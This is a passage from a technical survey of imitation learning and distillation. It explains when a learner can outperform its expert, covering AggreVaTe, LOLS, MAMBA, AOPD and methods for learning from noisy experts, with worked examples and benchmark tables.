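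*Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement* (2018) states that, in general, the learned policy can't be better than one step of policy improvement from the expert.

### An example with three states

A small example shows how much a single step can miss. A run has two decisions. At the start, action L leads to state a and action R to state b, both at zero cost. In either state, the learner can take the expert's action or one alternative, and then the run ends.

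| State | Cost of the expert's action | Cost of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.8 | 0 |

The expert goes left and pays 0.6. The best policy goes right, takes the alternative at b and pays nothing.

DAgger's learner receives the label L at the start and the expert's action at a. If it fits these labels perfectly, its task loss is 0.6, and the bound on that loss is also 0.6.

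AggreVaTe's learner tries both actions in each state it reaches. At a it finds that the alternative costs 0.5 instead of 0.6, so it switches. At the start it records the cost of each direction with the expert finishing the run, which gives

Q_E(start, L) = 0.6 and Q_E(start, R) = 0.8.

It therefore goes left and incurs a cost of 0.5. In the exact equality above, TΓ is 0.1 and the two error terms are zero, so the formula gives 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The 2014 bound, which doesn't include Γ, is still 0.6.

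Going right looks bad because the recorded cost of R is the cost the expert would incur from state b, and the expert doesn't take the zero-cost action available there. More data would not correct this figure, since 0.8 is the true value of Q_E(start, R). Even if an early policy had gone right and the learner had discovered how to finish from b at no cost, AggreVaTe would still assign R the cost of the expert's finish. A second step of policy iteration would find the optimum, because it would evaluate R by following the improved policy afterwards.

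The lemma itself ranks the policies correctly. For the optimal policy, going right contributes 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 and the free action contributes 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. The total, −0.6, is exactly the gap between the optimal policy and the expert. AggreVaTe misses this improvement because it rejects going right for its +0.2, without counting the −0.8 that the next action would contribute.

*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with the same structure. The learner chooses between two actions by comparing the losses that follow if the expert finishes the run. The loss is 1 after the first action and slightly larger after the second, so the learner takes the first. The two resulting states look identical to the learner, so it acts the same way in both, and the action it has learned to take there would give a far better result if it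 had started with the second action.

They call a policy locally optimal if no change to a single decision would improve its performance. Their theorem shows that a learner can have no regret on the expert's costs and still be arbitrarily far from locally optimal. The three-state learner is not locally optimal either if it has learned the free action at b, since changing L to R would then cut its cost from 0.5 to 0. AggreVaTe therefore doesn't guarantee even local optimality, which only requires considering one change at a time.

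*Truncated Horizon Policy Search* measures how bad this can get when costs shrink by a factor γ with each step into the future. It constructs a problem in which the available cost-to-go estimates differ from the optimal ones by ε, and the policy that acts greedily on them is worse than the optimal policy by at least the order of

γε / (1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10, ignoring constants. The estimates are close to the true optimal costs, but they rank the actions in the wrong order, and the policy can repeatedly make the resulting mistake.

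### Learners that beat their experts

Sun and colleagues tested this kind of improvement in 2017 with AggreVaTeD, a version of AggreVaTe for neural networks. After each batch of runs, it uses the expert's cost-to-go to make a small update to the network's weights, instead of retraining on an accumulated dataset. The four simulated control tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot), and making two simple robots, Walker and Hopper, move forward.

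For the first two tasks, the expert was a network trained by reinforcement learning that supplied an estimate of Q_E for every action, and the learner was a network with 16 hidden units. The expert never helped to choose the states in those tasks. For Walker and Hopper, the learner had the same structure as the expert, a network with 64 hidden units, and started from behaviour cloning. For these two tasks, the researchers estimated each cost-to-go from a single run in which the expert took over. Every update used 50 runs.

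| Task | Steps per run | Trials | Learner's reward relative to the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 500 | 10 | 25% higher |
| Acrobot | 200 | 10 | 5.8% higher |
| Walker | 100 | 5 | 5.4% higher |
| Hopper | 100 | 5 | 3% lower |

In three of the four tasks, the learner collected more reward than a suboptimal expert. But Sun and colleagues plotted the score of the best policy found so far, because the theorem guarantees only that some policy in the sequence is good. This favours the learner, because its best score is compared with a single score for the expert. If each measured score had a standard error of 1 per cent, the best of 100 equally good policies would appear about 2.5 per cent better than it was. This effect is too small to explain the 25 per cent margin, but the margins of 5 to 6 per cent are less certain.

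Ross and Bagnell's theorem doesn't cover these neural networks, because their loss isn't convex. The experiments show that the improvement can still occur without convexity, at least for very small networks and simple tasks.

An expert with more information did not guarantee a better learner. In a test where the expert saw the full state and the learner saw only the positions of the moving parts, AggreVaTeD reached 92 per cent of the expert's performance. On a task of parsing handwritten algebra, where the expert was optimal because it used the correct answers, AggreVaTeD reached 97 per cent. Γ is zero for an optimal expert, so the learner cannot improve on it.

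Cheng and colleagues later ran AggreVaTeD on the pole-balancing task with a deliberately weak expert, a partly trained network. Over eight random seeds, the median learner clearly outperformed the expert but didn't reach optimal performance. This matches the three-state example, where AggreVaTe's 0.5 lies between the expert's 0.6 and the optimal 0. But one task isn't enough to tell how much of the shortfall came from the one-step limit and how much from imperfect training.

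### A guarantee is not a forecast

All these theorems are upper bounds on the learner's cost, so a learner trained only on labels can still outperform its expert. However, no one can guarantee that it will do so for every task cost.

The three-state example has four possible runs, and DAgger's bound applies to each. Going right at the start adds 0.2 to the remaining cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and no other action adds anything, so u is 0.2 and each departure from the expert raises the bound by 0.2.

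| First action | Second action | Departures from the expert | DAgger's bound | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | Expert's | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| L | Alternative | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| R | Expert's | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| R | Alternative | 2 | 1.0 | 0 |

The policy that disagrees with the expert most has the worst bound and the lowest cost. A learner might end up with it by accident, for example if its policy class contains no policy that copies the expert. The bound would still hold, since the policy's cost of 0 is below 1.0. In the third row, however, one departure incurs the full cost of 0.2 that the bound allows, and DAgger's labels don't indicate whether a departure will lower or raise the cost.

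Predicting that the learner will not outperform the expert would require a lower bound on the learner's cost, and neither DAgger's theorem nor AggreVaTe's provides one. In this example, no lower bound above 0 could hold for every learner, because the policy in the last row has zero cost.

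## Methods that promise more than the expert, and the information they need

AggreVaTe's guarantee extends only one step beyond the expert because the expert finishes every run in its training data. A stronger guarantee requires more information, such as what happens when the learner finishes the run, how other experts would do, what kind of reward the task has, or how well each of the learner's own attempts turned out. This information determines which comparator the guarantee can use, and collecting it takes extra work.

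### The learner's own future costs

In the three-state example, AggreVaTe goes left because the expert never takes the zero-cost action in state b. A second round of policy iteration corrects this if the training data include b. In the first round, the learner discovers the zero-cost action at b and the slightly lower-cost alternative on the left. In the second round, the learner finishes the runs itself, so it records a cost of 0.5 for going left and 0 for going right, and it goes right.

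If training never visited b, the learner's action there is a matter of chance, and the second round may change nothing. If that action happens to match the expert's, going right still costs 0.8, so the learner keeps going left at a cost of 0.5. This policy is locally optimal, since going right would raise the cost to 0.8, and switching to the free action at b would have no effect because the learner never goes there.

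Chang and colleagues combine the two ways of finishing a run in LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search). They designed it for tasks such as parsing, in which a program builds its output through a series of linked decisions. For each training example and each step t, LOLS proceeds as follows:

1. The current learner makes the decisions before step t.
2. At step t the algorithm tries every available action.
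3. After each action, the expert finishes the run with probability β, and otherwise the current learner does.
4. The final loss, minus the loss of the best action tried, becomes that action's cost in a new training example.

A no-regret method then updates the policy. With β = 1, LOLS is almost identical to AggreVaTe. With β = 0, it does not use the expert and becomes reinforcement learning, which is much harder when the learner starts from scratch.

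Suppose β is 0.5 in the three-state example and the learner has already found the free action at b. The average recorded cost is then 0.55 for going left and 0.4 for going right, so the learner goes right. It would do so for any β below 5/7. Above that, the expert finishes so many of the runs from b that going right has the higher average recorded cost.

Chang and colleagues' Theorem 2, the negative result about local optimality described earlier, concerns β = 1. Theorem 3 covers the mixtures. Let π̄ be the policy that picks one of the N trained policies at random and follows it for a whole run. Then

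β [ J(π̄) − J(π_E) ] + (1 − β) G ≤ Tδ_N,

where G = Σ_{t=1}^{T} ( J(π̄) − min_{π∈Π} E_{s∼d_π̄^t} [ Q_π̄(s,π) ] ).

Each term of G is the amount by which the learner's cost would fall if the best policy in Π made the decision at step t and the learner made all the others. G can't be negative, and it is zero when no such substitution helps. With β = 0.5 and δ_N = 0, the theorem reduces to J(π̄) ≤ J(π_E) − G. If G is 3, for example, the learner's cost is at least 3 below the expert's. The learner is therefore either close to locally optimal or clearly better than the expert, however bad the expert is.

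The error δ_N may not vanish, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted policy class, because it compares the learner with an ideal that can choose a different action depending on who will finish the run. In the three-state example, that ideal goes left when the expert will finish, at a cost of 0.6, and right when the learner will, at a cost of 0. Its average cost is 0.3, but a learner that must choose one direction in advance can't do better than 0.4.

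Local optimality can also take extremely long to reach. For Theorem 4, Chang and colleagues consider policies that choose between two actions at each step and see only the step number, so a string of T zeros and ones describes each policy. An algorithm knows the exact cost of every policy and repeatedly moves to the best one that differs in a single digit. They assign the costs so that only one path leads downhill. For T = 3 it runs

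000 → 001 → 011 → 111 → 110.

The path has no shortcuts, because the only policies on it that differ from a given policy by one digit are the ones just before and after it. A result from combinatorics shows that the length of the longest such path grows in proportion to 2^T, which is about a billion for T = 30. LOLS can change several decisions in one update, but the costs in this construction force it along the same path. This is a worst-case result, and the construction doesn't work for a loss that counts wrong items.

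Mixing worked well in practice. Chang and colleagues trained a parser that reads a sentence from left to right and links each word to the word it depends on. They used three experts: an optimal one that always led to the best parse still possible, a suboptimal one that chose well only when the right action was obvious, and a bad one that picked arbitrary legal actions.

| Percentage of words linked correctly | Expert finishes | Either finishes (β = 0.5) | Learner finishes |
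|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal expert | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad expert | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

Mixing raised the score from 75.8 to 89.4 with the bad expert but made almost no difference with the optimal one. The expert plays no part in the last column, so the spread there, from 86.8 to 87.5, roughly shows how much scores vary by chance. Chang and colleagues don't report the experts' own scores, so the table doesn't prove that the learner outperformed every expert. But a parser that links nearly nine words in ten correctly has clearly outdone the bad expert, which acts arbitrarily.

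Letting the learner finish some of the sequences can also do harm. In part-of-speech tagging with an optimal expert, accuracy was 95.6 per cent when the expert finished every sequence and 94.1 per cent when the learner finished some of them. A bad expert would not have hurt the learner in this task, because the expert's later mistakes add the same number of errors whichever label the learner tries now, so they cancel out when the learner compares labels. A bad expert misleads the learner only when the current action affects how much the expert's later mistakes matter.

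LOLS has a further price, since it has to finish one run for every action at every step. Chang and colleagues give a variant for cases where this is impossible, such as laying out a web page, where each visitor sees only one version. The expert is the site's existing layout program, and a guarantee of nearly matching it would be worthless because the site already has it. The variant explores on a small share of visits and shows the learned layouts on the rest. Apart from the class error, its average regret is of the order of

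(KT)^{2/3} · ( log(N|Π|) / N )^{1/3},

where K is the number of choices at each step and N is the number of visits. With ten choices at each of ten steps and a million policies, reducing this to 0.1 takes about 330 million visits, leaving out constants.

### An expert that only shows where to look

LOLS learns about a state such as b only if one of its own policies visits it. In Ross and Bagnell's reversed procedure, NRPI (No-Regret Policy Iteration), the designer chooses where the learner practises by supplying a distribution ν_t of states for each step t. This distribution can come from the expert's runs, another policy or knowledge of the task. The algorithm draws a state from ν_t, tries an action and lets the current learner finish the run. The learner neither copies the expert's actions nor trains on the expert's costs.

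The expert's cost therefore drops out of the guarantee. For every policy π′ in Π,

J(π̄) ≤ J(π′) + Tε_regret + T · Q_max · D(ν,π′),

where Q_max is the largest possible cost-to-go. D(ν,π′) adds up the differences between the probabilities that ν_t and π′ give to each state, and averages the total over the T steps. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no states in common. The comparator can be the best policy in the class. If the practice states match the states that policy visits, NRPI eventually does as well.

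The last term severely penalises training on the wrong states. With T = 100 and Q_max = 100, it equals 10,000 × D. Keeping it below 1 requires D to be under 0.0001, so the two distributions must differ on less than 0.005 per cent of their probability.

In the three-state example, the expert's runs never contain b, while the optimal policy always makes its second decision there. D is then 1 and the penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, twice the highest possible cost of a run. If half of the practice for the second decision is at b, the penalty drops to 0.8. That equals the highest possible cost, so the bound still rules nothing out. With this practice, the learner would find the zero-cost action in the first round, and after the second round it would go right, for a cost of 0. The bound is too pessimistic here, but the learner does depend, as the bound implies, on practicing in the states the optimal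 policy visits.

Ross and Bagnell note that the designer could also change the practice states during training. If these states converged to those of an optimal policy in the class, the learner would always find such a policy. Ross and Bagnell knew of no method that guarantees this convergence.

### Several experts

A second expert can supply what the first one lacks, even if it is no better overall. Suppose that a second expert in the three-state example also goes left and incurs a cost of 0.6, but would take the zero-cost action if it were at b. The two experts have the same total cost. A learner that could use the lower of their two costs-to-go in each state would record a cost of 0 for going right, and would incur a total cost of 0.

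Cheng and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called MAMBA. They state it in rewards. In costs, its comparator is

f(s) = min_k V_k(s),

where V_k(s) is the expected remaining cost if expert k acts from state s onwards. If the algorithm knew these functions exactly, the average cost of its N policies would be

E[ f(s_1) ] − Δ_N + ε_N(Π) + γ_N,

where s_1 is the starting state and γ_N is the average regret. Δ_N is the saving from looking one step ahead, which means choosing the action with the lowest immediate cost plus expected f of the next state. ε_N(Π) measures how far the best policy in Π falls short of this rule, and is zero if Π contains it.

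Δ_N can't be negative. In any state, the learner could copy the expert with the lowest cost-to-go for one step. The same expert would still be available afterwards, so the expected remaining cost would be at most f(s), and the best action does at least as well. In the example with two experts, E[f(s_1)] is 0.6 and Δ_N is also 0.6, which gives a cost of 0.

The one-step rule is at least as good as every expert in every state. A simpler rule, which follows whichever expert has the lowest cost-to-go in the current state, has the same guarantee, but it reproduces a single expert if that expert is best everywhere. With only one expert, MAMBA's loss is the same as AggreVaTe's.

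MAMBA's drawback is that it has to learn the cost-to-go of every expert. A run gives the costs of only the expert who finished it, and the learner doesn't know beforehand which expert is best from a given state, so it has to rely on learned estimates. Errors in these estimates bias the training, and further rounds don't remove any bias that remains in them.

MAMBA can also look further ahead. A setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how many steps the learner takes on its own before the method uses the experts' estimated costs in place of the rest of the run. At λ = 0 the method makes a one-step improvement on the experts, and at λ = 1 it becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Larger values allow greater improvements but make the feedback noisier. In Cheng and colleagues' pole-balancing test with a weak expert, λ = 0.9 gave better results than λ = 0, although λ = 0.5 did worst.

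With λ = 0.9, they also varied the number of experts from one to eight, adding weaker ones each time. The weaker experts still helped in several tests, because a policy that performs poorly overall can be good in particular states. The benefit shrank in more complex tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk. The number of practice runs was fixed, so each additional expert left less data for estimating the costs of the others.

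MAMBA compares the learner with the best expert in a state even when the learner already outperforms every expert there. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement*, add the learner's current policy to the set of experts, so the comparator improves whenever the learner outperforms all the experts in a state. If there are no experts, the method reduces to reinforcement learning.

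The proof uses a snapshot of the learner from an earlier round. The resulting bound is never weaker than MAMBA's, but how much stronger it is depends on the quality of the snapshot, which the theorem doesn't predict. The algorithm decides which policy finishes a run by using optimistic estimates for the experts and a pessimistic one for the learner, so an expert takes over unless the learner is clearly better. On eight simulated control tasks with three experts each, this method achieved the best results of the six methods that Liu and colleagues compared. In one task it scored 645 with all three experts and less than 600 with any single expert.

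### Assumptions about the reward

All the methods so far observe the task's costs. A learner that sees only the expert's behaviour does not, but an assumption about the costs can partly replace this feedback. Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) assumes that the true reward is a weighted average of known features, with unknown, non-negative weights. In terms of costs, the features might be delay and fuel use, which the designer knows are both bad without knowing how bad each one is.

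Suppose policy A lowers the delay by 0.3 and raises fuel use by 0.1 compared with the expert driver, while policy B raises the delay by 0.1 and lowers fuel use by 0.3. Either policy could be worse than the driver, depending on the weights. But a learner that picks one of them by coin toss before each trip lowers both expected delay and expected fuel use by 0.1, so it beats the driver by 0.1 whatever the weights are.

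Syed and Schapire treat the search for such a mixture as a game. The learner chooses policies to maximize its advantage over the expert, and an opponent chooses the weights to minimize it. The value of the game is the advantage the learner can guarantee. It can't be negative, because the learner could always behave like the expert. It is positive only if some mixture of policies beats the expert under every permitted set of weights. In the earlier example of driving speeds, every reduction in delay uses an equal amount of extra fuel, so the value is zero.

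To find the mixture, the algorithm must find a good policy for each set of weights the opponent tries, which requires a model of the environment or a lot of practice in it. The list of features must also be complete. If passengers mind noise and the list omits it, a policy that saves time and fuel could still be worse than the driver.

### Extrapolating from a teacher's training

When the expert is a language model, its training history can suggest what the reward was. Developers often produce a teacher by taking a model, called the reference, and training it with rewards. A token that the teacher uses more often than the reference did is then presumably one that the reward favoured. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, use the log ratio

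log π_E(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

as an estimate of the reward for a response y to a prompt x. Standard on-policy distillation is equivalent to maximising this implied reward while penalising divergence from the reference, with equal weight on both. Yang and colleagues multiply the implied reward by a factor λ. Apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the ideal student then satisfies

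log π(y|x) = log π_E(y|x) + (λ − 1) [ log π_E(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ].

At λ = 1 the student matches the teacher, and above 1 it moves further from the reference in the same direction as the teacher. For example, if the reference gives the first of two answers a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the student would give it about 0.46 at λ = 1.25 and 0.52 at λ = 1.5.

Extrapolation is certain to help in an idealised case. Suppose the teacher is the exact optimum for a cost C(y) and a divergence penalty of weight κ, so its probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y)e^{−C(y)/κ}. The extrapolated student's probabilities are then proportional to π_ref(y)e^{−λC(y)/κ}, and its expected cost falls as λ rises, at a rate equal to the variance of the cost divided by κ. But real training doesn't reach the exact optimum. The log ratio also includes accidental effects of the teacher's training,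 and extrapolation strengthens those too.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained one copy of it with rewards on mathematics and another on code, then distilled each of these teachers into the original model.

| Average percentage correct | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Standard distillation (λ = 1) | 46.5 | 60.8 |
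| Extrapolation (λ = 1.25) | 48.0 | 62.1 |

At λ = 1.25, the students outperformed both teachers. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher's score only to 46.9, so the students' advantage was not simply due to the teachers stopping training too early. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and results could get worse, which Yang and colleagues attribute to students exploiting errors in the implied reward. Responses also grew longer as λ increased.

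The students beat their teachers by only 2.0 and 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues also chose 1.25 after comparing several values on these same benchmarks, which slightly favours the method. The advantage disappeared when the teacher was much larger than the student. A 30-billion-parameter teacher scored 59.7 per cent in mathematics, while a 4-billion-parameter student scored 42.6 with standard distillation and 45.3 with extrapolation. No theorem specifies when a student trained with extrapolation will outperform its teacher.

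A fixed teacher also gives the student only one direction to follow. Li, Yavuz and Joty (2026), in *RISE*, describe such a teacher as a hard ceiling and replace it with one extrapolated from the student's own progress. In each round, the algorithm updates the student by reinforcement learning, extends that update by up to 20 per cent to create a slightly more advanced teacher, then distils this teacher back into the student. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 62.7 per cent in mathematics, compared with 60.0 for reinforcement learning alone and 60.3 for using the extended model directly, without distillation.

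The rewards were necessary. When the researchers removed them and extrapolated only from the student's distillation updates, training collapsed within 60 steps. Accuracy on one benchmark dropped to 2.4 per cent as the model produced longer and longer texts. Extrapolation amplifies whatever change the model has just made, so training needs another source of information about whether that change was an improvement.

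### Task rewards combined with a teacher

If the task supplies a reward for each of the student's attempts, a training method can use those rewards to test whether the teacher's advice helps this particular student. A good teacher may recommend steps that only the teacher can follow through on, like an expert who takes a narrow road that the learner can't drive. *When to Follow the Teacher* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) shows that plain distillation from a better teacher can then make the student worse.

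Their example has a safe route and a difficult one. The teacher takes the difficult route 90 per cent of the time and succeeds 90 per cent of the time on either route. The student takes the difficult route 10 per cent of the time. It succeeds 90 per cent of the time on the safe route but only 10 per cent of the time on the difficult one. If failure costs 1, the teacher's expected cost is 0.10 and the student's is 0.18.

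Now suppose distillation moves all the student's probabilities part of the way towards the teacher's.

| Distance moved towards the teacher | Difficult route chosen | Success on the difficult route | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 0.18 |
| One tenth | 18% | 18% | 0.23 |
| Half | 50% | 50% | 0.30 |
| All | 90% | 90% | 0.10 |

The student starts to choose the difficult route before it can complete it. Distillation eventually improves a student that can match the teacher completely, but a student too small to do so may end up performing worse than before.

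Adding the task reward to the distillation objective doesn't reliably solve the problem. Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that for any fixed weight on the distillation term, there is a task in which the teacher is better than the student but a small update still lowers the student's expected reward. In the example above, the distillation term outweighs the reward term once its weight exceeds about 0.26.

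Their own method, Advantage-Based On-Policy Distillation (AOPD), uses the reward to decide which of the teacher's suggestions to follow. Let π be the current student and define

A(s,a) = V_π(s) − Q_π(s,a),

the expected saving if the student takes action a in state s and then finishes by itself. On texts that the current student has written, training maximises the average over states of

Σ_a π_E(a|s) · A(s,a) · log π_new(a|s).

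Because of A(s,a), training encourages the teacher's suggestions that help the student and discourages those that hurt. Without it, this would be a standard distillation objective that raises the probability of everything the teacher favours. At the start of the example, A is 0.08 for the safe route and −0.72 for the difficult one, so the student moves away from the difficult route even though the teacher prefers it.

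The improvement theorem considers one small update of size η, calculated exactly. In every state, the new policy's expected saving is

η · E_{a∼π_E} [ A(s,a)² ] / ( 1 + η · E_{a∼π_E} [ A(s,a) ] ).

The numerator contains a square and the denominator is positive for small η, so the saving is never negative. By the performance difference lemma, summing these savings over the states the new policy visits gives J(π_new) ≤ J(π). For plain distillation, the saving is η/(1 + η) times the teacher's average A, which can be positive or negative.

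The theorem compares the student with its own previous policy, so it doesn't imply that the student will ever catch up with a stronger teacher. But if the student does match the teacher, the next exact update can't make it worse, and will make it better if any action the teacher takes still has a non-zero A. Plain distillation would stop there, because its loss would already be at its minimum. AOPD's update at that point is the same as an ordinary reinforcement-learning update, so any further gain comes from the reward alone.

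Measuring A directly would require generating new continuations after each of the teacher's suggestions. Sabbaghi and colleagues show that A can instead be estimated from the student's ordinary attempts. If an attempt is better than the student's other attempts at the same problem, training raises the probability of each token the student chose, especially those the teacher also favours, and lowers the probability of the teacher's alternatives. If the attempt is worse, training does the opposite. The estimate is correct on average, but it can be very noisy when the teacher strongly favours a token that the student rarely writes. They therefore cap the ratio of the two models' probabilities at 4, which preserves the improvement theorem.

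The main mathematics experiment used a student with 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher with 4 billion.

| Percentage correct | Open-Thoughts | AIME24 | AMC | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.6 | 14.7 | 40.1 | 5.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.8 | 22.3 | 51.4 | 10.6 |
| Reinforcement learning plus distillation | 72.8 | 25.0 | 55.8 | 12.1 |
| Distillation (forward divergence) | 73.2 | 32.1 | 61.8 | 16.0 |
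| Distillation (reverse divergence) | 72.0 | 32.6 | 61.0 | 14.2 |
| AOPD | 78.4 | 35.0 | 65.1 | 15.8 |

AOPD did best on three of the four tests. Its lead on AIME24 is 2.4 points, which is less than one problem, since that competition has only 30. In coding, it had the highest score on HumanEval, but plain distillation did better on a test that covers several programming languages.

Gains were larger when the teacher was the student itself with access to the correct solution. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 52.1 per cent on AIME24, compared with 41.7 for plain distillation from the same teacher and 30.6 for reinforcement learning. On a 50-question biology test, however, one model's score fell from 36 to 32 per cent after training.

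Sabbaghi and colleagues also tested the teacher's preferred tokens one at a time. In each of 512 student responses, they replaced a single token with the one the teacher preferred, then had the student write the rest. Where the two models disagreed most, the replacement turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6 per cent of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8 per cent. Some of these reversals may have come from rewriting the rest of the response rather than from the token itself. Even so, the test provides no evidence that the teacher's preferred token helps this student on average.

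The benchmark results show that a student can learn more from the same teacher when rewards determine which advice it follows. The paper doesn't list the external teachers' own scores, so we can't tell from these results whether any student outperformed its teacher.

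## Experts who make mistakes: which errors the learner drops and which it copies

A learner can outperform its expert without any information about costs if the expert's mistakes are slips. Suppose a driver passes 20 forks in a run and knows the right road at each one, but accidentally takes the wrong road 5 per cent of the time. Each wrong turn has a cost of 1, so the driver's expected cost, J(π_E), is 1. A learner that always takes the road the driver takes most often at each fork has a cost of 0.

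The learner can be compared with the driver as observed, slips included, or with the clean policy, which is what the driver would do without the slips. It does better than the observed driver and as well as the clean policy. DAgger's theorem uses the observed driver as the comparator, and every slip the learner fails to copy counts as an error. Even the best policy disagrees with 5 per cent of the labels, so ε_N is 0.05, and with u = 1 the bound is 1 + 1 × 20 × 0.05 = 2.

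Labels still can't guarantee an improvement for every cost function: if the rare turns were shortcuts, dropping them would raise the cost.

### Averaging out the slips

Whether a learner drops the expert's slips depends on how it chooses its actions. A language model trained with log loss learns the expert's probabilities, so if it samples from them, it also takes the wrong road 5 per cent of the time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that a model that samples this way never outperforms the best of its experts if they all label the same inputs equally often, because its expected reward is the average of theirs.

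Lowering the sampling temperature shifts probability towards the most likely action, and at a temperature of zero the model always picks that action. If an expert acts optimally except for choosing at random with some fixed probability, a model trained on its actions outperforms the expert when the temperature is low enough. When the model is trained on several experts, lowering the temperature has the effect of taking a majority vote among them.

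Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in human chess games, limiting each model to games by players up to a maximum rating. At a temperature close to zero, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. Compared with ordinary sampling, the low temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that a low temperature removes occasional blunders.

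The model with a rating limit of 1500 didn't surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. As evidence, they found that moves in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher limits.

A vote among experts can correct many of their mistakes if those mistakes are independent. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 experts on a fictional world, each of whom knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the experts' texts answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature zero, but only about 20 per cent at a temperature of 1. For a typical fact, about 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 give many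 different wrong ones. If 30 of those 80 shared a misconception, it would win the vote. A model can still avoid shared misconceptions if experts write mostly about what they know, because the well-informed then supply most of the text on each subject.

### When one slip spoils the rest of the run

In the example of the forks, the driver carries on as before after each slip. In a long calculation, a single slip can make everything after it useless. Sriraman and colleagues base their noisy-expert explanation for the success of on-policy distillation on this. In their model, the observed expert is

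π_E = (1 − η) π_c + η ν,

where π_c is the clean policy, ν is a noise policy, and η is the probability that the noise picks the action at any given step. They judge the learner against π_c.

Cloning has to learn from runs that contain the slips and all their consequences. With η = 0.05 and T = 100, the probability of a run without slips is 0.95^100, or about 1 in 169. In the worst case, the states after the first slip contain no information about how the clean policy would have continued. Sriraman and colleagues proved that cloning may then need more data than it would with a clean expert by a factor of about

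(1 − η)^{−(T+2)}.

With T = 100, this is about 2.8 for η = 0.01 (one slip per run on average), 187 for η = 0.05, and 7.7 billion for η = 0.2. No method that relies on recorded runs can avoid the exponential growth in general, even if it knows η and ν exactly.

On-policy queries do avoid it. When the learner acts and the expert only labels, the expert's slips never take effect. Each slip spoils one label, and the next state depends on what the learner did. Sriraman and colleagues' algorithm, NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning), assumes that the learner knows η and ν:

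1. Every policy in Π starts with the same weight.
2. The learner performs a run with the weighted mixture of all the policies.
3. The noisy expert labels each state in the run with one action.
4. For each policy π, the algorithm calculates how probable these labels would be if π were the clean policy, using (1 − η)π + ην. It multiplies the weight of π by this probability raised to the power 1/T, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.
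5. After n rounds of steps 2 to 4, the algorithm picks a round at random and returns its mixture.

Step 4 is a no-regret update for the log loss. Without the noise term, a single mistake by the expert could eliminate the correct policy, because a deterministic policy that picks "left" assigns zero probability to the label "right".

Bringing the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's runs and the clean policy's runs down to ε takes NAIL on the order of

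T² · log|Π| / ( ε² (1 − η)² )

runs. This is polynomial in T. Sriraman and colleagues also constructed a problem in which every algorithm needs a number of runs that grows at least linearly with T, so in general some dependence on the horizon is unavoidable.

### Noise of an unknown kind

A learner rarely knows how often its expert slips. Suppose an expert driver labels one fork "left" 70 per cent of the time and "right" 30 per cent. The driver may intend to go left and slip 30 per cent of the time, intend to go right and slip 70 per cent of the time, or vary the route on purpose. The labels fit all three explanations, but the policies the driver intends may perform very differently.

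Sriraman and colleagues exclude the second explanation by assuming that the clean policy is deterministic, and the third by limiting the noise. Let ρ be the highest probability that ν gives to any one action. The clean policy's action then appears with a probability of at least 1 − η, and any other action with a probability of at most ηρ. The clean action is sure to be the most frequent one if 1 − η is greater than ηρ, which means

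η(1 + ρ) < 1.

If the noise always produces the same wrong action, ρ is 1 and η must be below 0.5. If the noise is spread evenly over 100 actions, ρ is 0.01 and η can be as high as 0.99. A learner can therefore still learn from an expert that makes mistakes most of the time, as long as those mistakes are spread over many actions.

Under this condition, a second algorithm called NAILGUN needs only upper limits on η and ρ. In each state it takes the action with the most weight behind it, and it multiplies a policy's weight by a factor r whenever that policy's action matches the expert's label. For limits of η = 0.2 and ρ = 0.01, r is 20. In a state where some candidate differs from the clean policy, at least 80 per cent of the labels match the clean policy and at most 0.2 per cent match the candidate. The ratio of the candidate's weight to the clean policy's weight then changes by an expected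 factor of at most

0.8 × 1/20 + 0.002 × 20 + 0.198 × 1 = 0.278.

Wrong candidates lose weight so quickly that the number of runs doesn't depend on T.

The next table gives the number of runs in each bound, leaving out constants, for T = 100, a million policies and ε = 0.1. The figures for cloning and NAILGUN assume a deterministic clean policy, and the NAILGUN figures also assume ρ = 0.01.

| Slip rate η | Cloning | NAIL | NAILGUN |
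|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 27,000 | 15 million | 150 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 trillion | 22 million | 220 |

At the lower slip rate, NAIL's bound is worse than cloning's, partly because it also covers clean policies that act at random. NAIL's bound becomes the better one as the noise or the horizon grows.

### Tests with noisy teachers

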